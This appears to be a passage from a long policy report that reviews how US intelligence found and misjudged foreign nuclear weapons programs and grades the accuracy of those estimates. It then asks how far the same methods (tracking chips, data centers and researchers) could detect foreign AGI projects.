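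The discovery began in July 1960, when an employee of the American firm that had built the Soreq reactor told the U.S. embassy in Tel Aviv that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. Washington asked for more information but gave the request only routine priority. In September, an Israeli official told the American ambassador during a helicopter tour that the site was a textile plant. Military attachés then took photographs that clearly showed the reactor dome.

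In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, returned from Israel, where he had been the Israeli commission's guest. He had noticed that the Israelis were training far more nuclear specialists than their declared plans required, and one of his hosts had mentioned working with gram quantities of plutonium. On 8 December the agencies judged that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the project.

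The committee attributed the missed clues to honest mistakes in sharing and following up information. Cohen and Burr mention the possibility that sympathetic officials withheld reports or that President Eisenhower deliberately ignored the clues. The National Security Archive finds it odd that the post-mortem never mentions photographs from the U-2 spy plane, and speculates that there was a more secret version. Secrecy about aerial photography could explain the omission just as well, so the omission is weak evidence of a cover-up.

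After finding the reactor, American officials still didn't know whether Israel also had a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. At a White House meeting on 19 December, Eisenhower's science adviser doubted it. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered that it would make no sense for the Israelis to do only part of the job. McCone was right, but according to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*, the question remained unresolved in American reports until the late 1960s.

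American visits to Dimona, where Israel had put the separation plant underground, also failed to settle whether the site was for weapons. Haaretz reports that a team in 1964 judged its purpose peaceful for the time being, though ambitious for a country like Israel. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, inspectors in January 1965 found a good deal of disorganization but no weapons-related activity, even though Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina.

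The agencies were roughly right about Israel's intentions, although they could not establish what it had built, even with people on the site. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, from September 1961, said only that Israel had "possibly" decided to build nuclear forces. In a later estimate, written before China's first test and reproduced by The Black Vault, the agencies expected Israel to try to make a weapon within several years unless outside pressure deterred it.

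The delay in finding Dimona may have mattered more than the delay with India in 1998, because a program that still depends on foreign suppliers is easier to stop than one that needs only a prime minister's order. Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had found Dimona a year or two earlier, it might have ended the project by pressing France and Norway. Nobody can know whether that would have worked, and France had its own reasons to help.

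### China: the right site and the wrong material

In August 1964 satellite photographs convinced American analysts that a facility at Lop Nur, in western China, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But in a special estimate on 26 August they judged that China would probably not test before the end of the year, because they had identified only one reactor that could make plutonium and they thought it had not run long enough.

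China tested on 16 October. Debris from the explosion showed that the bomb used enriched uranium, not plutonium. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou, which analysts had seen in photographs but had thought was years away from making weapons material.

Much as in 1947, analysts had one piece of evidence for an early date and an argument about materials for a later one, and they believed the argument. They hedged better this time, writing that they could not rule out a test in 1964, and in late September Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned publicly that one might come soon. They also overestimated how long China would need after a test to produce a crude weapon. In the estimate that The Black Vault reproduces, they expected it to take about two years, but a Chinese bomber dropped one in May 1965, seven months after the first test.

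### North Korea's reactor

The CIA spotted North Korea's reactor almost as early as it could have. By April 1984 it had recognized that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, a known research center, would be able to make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium. But for more than seven years the intelligence agencies declined to say that the reactor was part of a weapons program, according to Froscher's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019), which draws on the declassified papers and his own years as a CIA analyst and manager.

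In 1986 the CIA reasonably thought North Korea was unlikely to put a mainly military reactor at a known research center or agree to open it to inspection. Analysts later found signs of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, and many took it as a sign of military intent. But the fuel's metal casing corrodes in storage ponds, so North Korea would have had to reprocess the fuel whatever its intent. The reactor also resembled Calder Hall, which Britain had built to produce both military plutonium and electricity. Analysts could not have determined from such a design, however well they knew it, which purpose mattered to Pyongyang.

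At the end of 1991 the agencies began to refer to North Korea's "nuclear weapons program" as a fact. Froscher finds no new technical evidence in the declassified record to explain the change. He suspects that press coverage and the shock of discovering Iraq's program contributed. The new judgment was correct, though partly by luck if the analysts changed their minds mainly because of Iraq. Froscher thinks their earlier caution had made it easier for policymakers to ignore the problem.

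International inspectors arrived in North Korea in May 1992. The government told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, but their samples suggested it had separated more. American satellite photographs showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites, where further samples might have revealed the true amount. North Korea refused access to the sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

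That November the agencies estimated a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already made one or two weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and three officials who dealt with North Korea at the time later complained of "precision without accuracy." In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the known facilities and postpone the question of past plutonium production.

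While Yongbyon was frozen, the agencies looked for secret sites elsewhere. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium works. North Korea let American inspectors in after months of talks, in return for 400,000 tons of food aid. They found no reactor or reprocessing plant and concluded that the site was unsuitable for either. The agency's director had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever it signed, and Froscher thinks this conviction probably led to the mistake. The conviction was largely right, because North Korea was pursuing a second route to the bomb elsewhere.

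### Following the purchases

The second route was uranium enrichment. Reports that North Korea was buying related equipment went back to the mid-1980s, and by the late 1990s the country seemed to be getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official at the time, recalled that the evidence was at first "very, very spotty." In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001. The agency also said North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade.

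When American diplomats raised the matter that October, a senior North Korean official ambiguously acknowledged the program. The 1994 agreement collapsed within months, and North Korea resumed making plutonium.

No outsider is known to have seen a North Korean enrichment plant until 2010, when officials there showed one to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, a New York Times report from early 2018, notes that North Korea had installed it undetected in an old building at Yongbyon, although satellites watched the site regularly. Analysts had correctly inferred from the purchases what kind of program to expect, but the purchases were a poor guide to where it was or how fast it was growing.

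The link to Pakistan was Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network bought and made parts in several countries, so no customer had to build the whole industry itself, which made each one harder to spot. But anyone who got inside the network could learn about several programs at once, as American and British intelligence eventually did.

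In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libya gave up its program that December. Inspectors then learned that Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but had run only small test assemblies of an older type. An analyst with a complete list of its orders would have known what Libya wanted, but could still have greatly overestimated what it had achieved. Libya also handed over a bomb design from Khan's network, and investigators could not be sure who else had copies.

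### Why was North Korea faster than expected in 2016–17?

By 2017 the agencies had been watching North Korea's nuclear work for over thirty years. Early that year they told the new Trump administration that North Korea would need four years or more to build a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. One official remembered estimates that it would happen in 2020, or perhaps even 2022. In July North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile. In September it set off what was probably a hydrogen bomb, and in November it tested a missile with enough range to reach any part of the United States.

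Intelligence officials told the newspaper that two of their assumptions had been wrong. They had expected North Korea to need about as long as other countries had during the Cold War, although it now had computer modeling and foreign expertise. They had also underestimated how much priority Kim Jong Un gave the program, much as their predecessors had underestimated Stalin's determination. North Korea's visible failures may also have reassured them. Seven of the eight intermediate-range missiles it tested in 2016 blew up or broke apart, but it was apparently developing a better engine in a parallel program.

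A spokesman for the director of national intelligence called it "dead wrong" to suggest that the agencies had not seen the tests coming, and said that North Korea's progress was within their projected range. That may be true, but Admiral Hillenkoetter made a similar defense in 1949, when he counted from the earliest date in the estimate rather than the most probable one. A better defense is that the tests did not show that North Korea had a finished weapon. Hecker thought the country needed at least two more years of testing, or until about 2020, before it could threaten American cities. The agencies clearly misjudged the pace of testing, but whether they also misjudged the date of a usable weapon depends on what counts as usable.

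At the end of 2017, intelligence agencies disagreed even about the size of North Korea's nuclear arsenal. According to WRAL, most thought it had 20 or 30 weapons, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it had more than 50.

### Syria and Iran

In 2007 the head of Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, showed American officials photographs of a reactor under construction in eastern Syria that matched North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. One picture showed the head of North Korea's nuclear fuel production at the site. The reactor was less than 100 miles from Iraq, where the United States had an army. Israel bombed it that September.

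American officials said in 2008 that they had high confidence that the building had been a reactor but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium. The same missing evidence had not troubled McCone in 1960. His successors were more careful, perhaps because of Iraq, although they had no convincing peaceful explanation for the reactor either.

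Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group described the site. Iran disclosed a second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, in a letter to the IAEA in September 2009, shortly before Western leaders announced it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a report that Iran wrote the letter only after learning that Western intelligence had found the plant.

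Fordow supported the agencies' 2007 judgment that Iran would probably use covert sites if it made uranium for a bomb. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a weapon. Even so, it could not show whether Iran's leaders had decided to build one.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, including Natanz and Fordow. The attackers knew where the plants were, and inspectors had been measuring Iran's enriched uranium for years. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade, on the day the attacks began. The agency's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the uranium further. Five months later inspectors still could not verify how much had survived or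 where it was.

Officials also disagreed about the damage. In a preliminary assessment that leaked within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran back by months, while CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because rebuilding a large enrichment plant might well take years, but a country that still has most of its enriched uranium may need only a small one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that the last stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories, which is why governments have mainly watched the production of fissile material. Iran had already produced that material before the strikes, and the bombing ended the inspections that kept track of it.

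### What did inspectors find for themselves?

Under the standard agreement with the IAEA, a country declares its nuclear facilities and inspectors check that no material goes missing from them. Inspectors have done this well, and Baker knows of no country that tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under these safeguards. Countries seeking a bomb set up secret facilities instead, as Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did while under such agreements. The inspectors, who were not there to look for secret facilities, repeatedly failed to notice them.

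Baker finds that inspectors investigated secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers after the Gulf War. He found no country where the IAEA's ordinary procedures were the main reason for such an investigation. Four countries are a small sample, and the IAEA says little about where its leads come from, but he found no expert who disagreed. The tip about Syria's reactor came only after Israel had bombed it, and inspectors took several more years to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

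After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit many more places at short notice. Baker reports no known major failure in countries that have accepted it, but the protocol has rarely been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon while applying it. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with such a protocol for undeclared activities.

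Inspectors rely on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look, but the agencies also need inspectors. Satellites had shown North Korea's reprocessing building for years, but it took inspectors' samples, which American experts helped evaluate, to cast doubt on how much plutonium North Korea said it had separated there. Inspectors can also check a government's explanations. Syria told them that some suspicious material was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Governments that distrust American intelligence may also believe the IAEA, and this became more important after 2003.

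The agencies' own sources each miss different things. A satellite can watch an entire country but can't see through the roof of an old building. Purchase records can reveal a centrifuge program before anyone has found the plant, and a scientist who has been inside a building can explain what it is for. But North Korean scientists rarely travel, so foreign services have hardly ever recruited one. Intercepted messages can reveal plans, but WRAL doubts that American hacking has produced much in North Korea, which has so few computers. Dimona shows why agencies have to combine these sources. The Norwegian sale, the intercepted report and Bergmann's remark each had an innocent explanation or an obvious flaw, but together they would have been hard to dismiss.

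### Programs that nobody found

The table can include only programs that somebody found. If a country worked on a bomb in the 1970s, gave up and destroyed the records, its program would be missing from the table, and the true average delay would be longer than these cases suggest. The column on decisive sources also underrepresents intercepts, because governments release them less readily than photographs and diplomats' memoranda.

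Baker gives reasons to think that few successful programs remain hidden. A government that builds a bomb to deter its enemies or gain prestige normally wants others to know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. These reasons apply less to programs that failed or stopped early. Inspectors missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea, neither of which led to a bomb. Evidence that is detected can also remain ambiguous. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear explosion, and experts still disagree about whether it was one.

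Deterrence might also give governments less reason to reveal AGI than to reveal nuclear weapons. A bomb deters other countries only if they know about it, but a government could use AGI for research, spying or cyberattacks in secret.

### From a data center to a model

An agency that has located a very large data center in another country should not report an AGI project on that evidence alone. Like the Yongbyon reactor, the data center could serve more than one purpose, so its existence may not show what its owners intend.

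Knowing a developer's intentions also wouldn't reveal its progress. Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges that it never ran, and a developer may likewise have chips that it can't yet connect or use well. North Korea's failed missiles suggest the opposite mistake, underestimating progress, because a company with a disappointing public model may have a better one that it keeps for itself.

Even access to the site might not reveal what the developer can do. American visitors to Dimona didn't find the underground plant, and visitors to a data center could see the chips without learning what the models running on them can do. A developer can also copy a finished model to another site far more easily than Iran could move its uranium. An agency that found the data center and later saw it destroyed would still have to ask whether a copy existed elsewhere.

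## How accurate is the record as a whole?

The Soviet, Indian and Iraqi cases are famous because agencies got something badly wrong, so they show how mistakes happen but not how often. When India tests a bomb without warning, Congress and the newspapers want to know why, but nobody holds an inquiry when analysts correctly say that Norway isn't building one. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist who spent several years collecting old estimates from government archives, wrote in a 2018 article for Good Authority that inquiries expose failures "rather than the baseline of competence."

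To find that baseline, someone has to take a large set of estimates, decide what would have made each one right, and count how many were. An official who tried to do this for the CIA's national estimates wrote in *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* that "it proved to be impossible." After nearly twenty years there were 1,200 to 1,500 estimates, containing at least 25,000 separate judgments. According to *How Good Batting Average*, officials in the 1950s wrote nearly 150 "validity studies" over seven years, reviewing most of the national estimates from that time. That makes it a little unfair to say, as Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) do in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, that US intelligence has never systematically checked its accuracy and has only investigated its most visible mistakes. For nuclear programs, though, outside scholars have done most of the counting.

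### What a high score can hide

Suppose analysts assess 100 states, of which 5 have a secret weapons program. Someone who answers "no" for every state will be 95 percent accurate but miss all 5 programs.

An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is how often something is true across all similar cases, and a breakdown of the errors into missed programs and false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 states have nuclear programs, a base rate of 5 percent. An agency that reports no programs at all is right about 95 states. An agency that finds four of the five programs but wrongly reports programs in ten other states is right about only 89, yet it is far more useful to a president. It also causes trouble, because only 4 of its 14 warnings are correct.

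### Nearly 200 judgments from 1957 to 1966

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) grades American judgments about whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons or would come to want them. The judgments come from national estimates written in seven of the years from 1957 to 1966. A judgment was right if it gave odds above 50 percent and the event happened within the stated time, usually ten years, or if it gave odds below 50 percent and the event didn't happen in that time. Miller excluded 54 judgments that were too vague to test because they used words such as "might" or "possibly."

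Close to 80 percent of the remaining 199 judgments were right. In the *Online Appendix*, Miller separates forecasts that a country would seek weapons from forecasts that it wouldn't. We can also use his figures to calculate how well someone who always answered "no" would have done.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgments | 43 | 156 |
| Share that were right | 49% | 87% |
| Score for always answering "no" | 58% | 64% |
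| Real cases that analysts missed | 4 of 18 | 13 of 56 |
| False alarms where there was no real case | 18 of 25 | 8 of 100 |

In the 1950s the analysts did worse than they would have by always answering "no." They did much better in the 1960s, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. They continued to miss a little under a quarter of the real cases.

Their confidence also became more reliable. Only 6 of the 14 judgments they stated as certainties in 1957–58 came true, compared with 29 of 31 in 1960–66. When their wording implied odds of 75 percent, the event happened 35 percent of the time in the earlier estimates and 76 percent in the later ones.

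These results depend on knowing which countries sought weapons, and scholars disagree about some of them. Miller therefore repeated the test with another scholar's list. Accuracy still rose, from 49 to 83 percent. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability analysts gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. On the second list, the analysts scored 0.381 in 1957–58, worse than if they had always answered "50 percent," and 0.147 in the 1960s.

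### Why did the estimates improve?

Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from their early failures. In the 1950s they had wrongly said, at least twice for each country, that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany wanted the bomb. The agencies reviewed their 1958 estimate in a post-mortem that year and a validity study in 1960. Accuracy improved most for the countries they had marked as intelligence targets in 1958. Judgments about those countries were about 70 percentage points more likely to be right in the 1960s, compared with 14 points for the others.

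Miller also tests other explanations for the improvement. President Kennedy cared more about the spread of nuclear weapons than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already reached 92 percent in 1960, before Kennedy took office. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came later still, in 1963. New people don't seem to explain it either, because the board that supervised the estimates had as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958. The United States began using Corona spy satellites in mid-1959, but they photographed nuclear sites in countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for Western Europe and Japan. The analysts also didn't raise their score by becoming vaguer, since about a quarter of their judgments were too vague to grade in the 1950s and a slightly smaller share were in the 1960s.

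This is good evidence that analysts learned, but they may have learned less than the numbers suggest. Eight countries account for 119 of the 199 judgments, and once analysts stopped expecting West Germany to build a bomb, each later estimate counted as another correct judgment. What they learned may have been a handful of lessons about particular allies rather than a general skill. But they did not simply start saying "no" for every country. In the 1960s they forecast 51 times that a country would seek weapons, and they were right 43 times.

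### Why do other studies find too many false alarms, or too few?

Miller also graded a 1974 estimate and found that 89 percent of its judgments were right. Schneider (2020), in *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, treats the same estimate as an exaggeration because it predicted that several more states would soon build nuclear arsenals. In his account, US intelligence has never been fully correct about the spread of nuclear weapons and has typically overestimated it.

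Miller and Schneider can both be right, because Miller grades each judgment separately while Schneider asks whether the overall forecast came true. "Fully correct" is also a demanding standard. The estimates of the 1960s contained about 31 testable judgments each. If those judgments were independent, which they weren't, an agency with an 87 percent chance of getting each one right would get all of them right only about 1 percent of the time.

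Schneider's main explanation is that analysts paid too much attention to capabilities. A rich country with reactors and good physicists looks like a future nuclear power even if its leaders don't want a bomb. *Watching the Bear*, on estimates of Soviet forces, describes another reason to overestimate. Analysts feared that an underestimate could bring disaster, but thought an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary defense spending.

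Policymakers then stated the forecasts with more confidence than the forecasts warranted. After India's 1974 test, two government studies said only that it could lead other countries to follow. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, concluded that further spread was "probably inevitable." The United States responded by organizing talks among the main exporters of nuclear technology, which led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its common export rules. This response makes the accuracy of the forecasts harder to judge. If those rules stopped even one country from building a bomb, a forecast that it would build one was wrong partly because governments had acted on it.

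Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount also found that overestimates were the usual error. Their 2006 conference paper *Misunderestimation*, which preceded their 2014 article "Misestimation," examined whether American agencies had correctly judged the progress of nuclear programs in 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. Koch reports in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article, that Montgomery counted nine overestimates, including those for Libya, North Korea and Iran. One reason may be that building a bomb is harder than it looks. Every country has taken longer than the Manhattan Project did, according to Montgomery's Wilson Center profile.

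Montgomery and Mount mainly blame the influence of existing policy on intelligence. For example, warnings about North Korea's uranium enrichment grew more ominous as relations with Washington worsened in the early 2000s. But the warnings could also have worsened relations, since they helped destroy the agreement between the two countries. Montgomery considered those warnings dubious in 2010, months before North Korea revealed its enrichment plant, so scholars who grade the estimates can also be wrong.

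Bollfrass's results were much more favorable. In his article for Good Authority, he calculated that British and American estimates were correct "well over 90 percent of the time," while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. His larger study concentrated on the West German, Chinese, Indian, Argentine and Pakistani programs, according to the Belfer Center's summary, *The Half-Lives of Others*.

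Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Montgomery and Mount look only at states thought to have tried to build a bomb, so agencies get no credit for correctly dismissing the many that didn't. They also give one verdict for each program, while Bollfrass counts individual estimates. An agency could write ten sound estimates of a country and then one overestimate, as American agencies roughly did with Iraq between 1991 and 2002. Bollfrass's method would score that record at about 91 percent, while Montgomery and Mount's could count it as one overestimated program.

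In Miller's figures, false alarms outnumbered missed cases by 18 to 4 in 1957–58, but missed cases outnumbered false alarms by 13 to 8 in the 1960s. The direction of error did change at about the time Bollfrass says, but the ratio was nowhere near ten to one. His 90 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what an analyst who always answered "no" would have scored on the same estimates. It is good evidence that the agencies were usually right, but weaker evidence that they would notice the next secret program.

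### Which parts of an estimate are most reliable?

The agencies have generally been better at judging what a country has than what it will do. Bollfrass shows this for India and Argentina from the 1960s through the 1980s in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*. His study includes only full assessments that an agency or committee issued in its own name to senior decision-makers. These assessments usually described existing capabilities accurately, and clear overestimates were a minority. When analysts admitted that they didn't know something, it was mostly about intentions.

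Even so, they could miss an entire plant. Argentina began a secret uranium enrichment project in 1978 and announced it in November 1983, and none of the earlier American, British or West German assessments mentioned it. The CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981. A former Argentine official said that an American attaché had asked to inspect it and that his hosts had camouflaged everything. British analysts wrote in 1979 that they had no evidence that Argentina intended to start a weapons program. Bollfrass thinks they were right about the intention, although historians still dispute it. If so, they reached the right conclusion without knowing about the plant, and knowing about it might have led them to the wrong one.

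Predicted dates are the least reliable part of the record. Miller found that judgments with a time frame narrower than ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right, even after he controlled for the period and the kind of country. In October 1964, American analysts thought India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970, but India didn't have an arsenal of that size for another two decades. In 1969, British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the prediction was strictly correct, though a minister who had relied on it would probably have considered it wrong.

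The length of the forecast also changes how easy it is to be right. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the standard formula for a risk that stays the same every year:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If a country has a 5 percent chance of starting a program each year, the chance that it does so within five years is 23 percent, and within ten years it is 40 percent. Predicting that it won't start one is therefore much safer over five years than over ten. American estimates switched from covering ten years to covering five in the 1980s, and Miller left the later ones out because the comparison would have been unfair.

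Tetlock and his colleagues also scored forecasts by outside experts. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 they could check the answers. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. Their lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb by 2022, which suggests that they had thought this more likely than the generalists had. The results give some support to the idea that expertise helps, but Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that the forecasters had to hurry.

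### Did more information help?

More information usually helped agencies describe what a country had built. West Germany had much weaker spying capabilities than the United States, but it sold Argentina its first power reactor and knew a good deal about Argentine technology. Bollfrass also found that assessments tended to be more accurate where international inspections were stricter. This may be partly because governments with nothing to hide are both more willing to accept inspectors and easier to assess.

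More information did not reliably help analysts judge intentions. India was an open democracy whose politicians and scientists argued about nuclear weapons in public, but analysts still had to decide which statements mattered. Many also assumed that India would not use plutonium from its Canadian-supplied reactor for an explosion, although Indian officials had openly said that their agreements allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. Larger programs were also harder to judge, even though they leave more to observe.

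West German intelligence avoided many errors about India's nuclear program by reporting facts with little analysis, which, as Bollfrass notes, gave it few chances to be wrong. This approach would score well on accuracy alone, but a government deciding how to deal with India would have learned little about what to expect.

### Can this record say anything about AGI?

Scholars can grade a 1957 forecast about Sweden because they now know that Sweden never built a bomb. AGI has no past cases from which to calculate a base rate, and only a few states and companies could plausibly build it soon. Bollfrass's 90 percent and Miller's 80 percent are therefore not estimates of the chance that an agency's judgment about a foreign AGI project is right.

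With AGI, the question of whether a project exists may have the opposite problem from the example of 100 states. Several leading AI companies openly say they are trying to build AGI. Someone who always answered "yes" about them would score well without knowing how soon any of them will succeed, the question on which the nuclear record is weakest.

Analysts tracking AGI will probably also learn more slowly. Analysts in the 1950s and 1960s reassessed the same countries every year or two, and could compare their old judgments with what those governments had done since. Analysts tracking AGI may wait years for such feedback, if it comes at all. Some improvement may be possible without it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that national security officials were overconfident, but that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty.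 Such training wouldn't give analysts more evidence about AGI, but it might make them more honest about how little they have.

The estimates of 1957 and 1958 may be the most relevant part of the record, because an agency just starting to assess foreign AGI projects is in a position more like that of analysts in 1957 than in 1966. The 1957 estimate was the first American survey of nuclear proliferation worldwide, and only 39 percent of its testable judgments were right. Across the two estimates, more than half of the judgments that analysts stated as certain were wrong. Two estimates are a small sample, and AGI analysts won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

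## Does an AGI project leave traces like those of a bomb program?

The analysts of 1957 misjudged which countries wanted a bomb, but they knew what a bomb program looked like because the United States had run one. A country had to obtain uranium, build large plants, gather specialists and buy unusual equipment, and it usually finished by testing a weapon. An AGI project also needs scarce inputs, large sites, specialists and purchases, but it doesn't have to end with anything outsiders would notice.

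| Trace | Bomb program | AGI project | Is tracking easier or harder for AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium ore, then enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Easier at the factory, harder after the chips are sold |
| Large sites | Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants | Data centers with heavy cooling and power equipment | Easier to find if very large, harder to tell what they are for |
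| Specialist staff | Nuclear engineers, chemists and explosives experts | AI researchers | Easier to identify while they publish, harder to tell secret work from ordinary jobs |
| Purchases | Centrifuge parts, pure metals and vacuum pumps | Chips, chillers, generators and transformers | Harder, because many ordinary companies buy the same things |
| Final event | Usually a test explosion | Nothing that outsiders can count on | Much harder |

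### Chips, purchases and people

People found uranium in many countries once they looked for it, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) study how governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. They note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

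China is building its own supply of AI chips, and outsiders estimate its output much as American analysts once estimated Soviet plutonium from ore. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, bases its estimate for the Chinese company Huawei on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch's conclusion would therefore hold even if its assumptions about smuggling were very wrong, although it also depends on how much computing Huawei gets from each chip. The American analysts of 1947 should have tested their ore figure in the same way.

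Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate, which it calls very uncertain, that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and six months of government records for diverted chips, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

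Inspections don't necessarily reveal smuggling. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen described how smugglers who knew inspectors were coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other equipment. An inspector who checked only the numbers would have thought nothing was missing.

Researchers are another possible trace. The CIA traced German scientists in the Soviet Union through their letters home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and an intelligence agency could follow many of them through their papers, conference talks and job changes. But an AI researcher's job reveals less than a plutonium chemist's, because hundreds of ordinary companies hire AI researchers and few employers need plutonium chemists.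 Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research within several years, and those systems would leave no letters or job changes to follow.

### Where are the world's AI chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has identified facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them.

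The 15 percent probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large sites in the United States. Epoch estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered by late 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second counts as two. Koopmanschap and Barten seem to have applied the percentage to a later total of 20.2 million. If the 13 sites still held 2.5 million, their share would be only about 12 percent.

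The 20.2 million figure is also almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch estimated in April 2026 that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

A more important problem is that the 15 percent measures how far Epoch had got with its search, not how many chips anyone could find. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute by September 2026, across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. The database's *Methodology* gives 45 percent for November, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. Epoch thus roughly tripled its coverage in a year, using mostly public sources.

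The rest of the compute isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch looks mainly for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those it lists are American. Its coverage of China has been thinner. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on AI supercomputers and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

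The 78 percent is an estimate of who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners explains that Nvidia regularly discloses roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch divides this share among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. For example, it attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft. This gives a fair idea of how many chips Microsoft has bought but doesn't show which buildings they are in.

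That leaves about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million. Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, and they treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But the largest hidden cluster could exceed that, because a government could secretly take over chips that belong to a well-known company, and a count of missing chips would not include them.

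### What can a satellite show?

Data centers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they need cooling equipment, which usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch also looks for rows of backup generators and for a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse or factory may have one of these, but the combination is distinctive.

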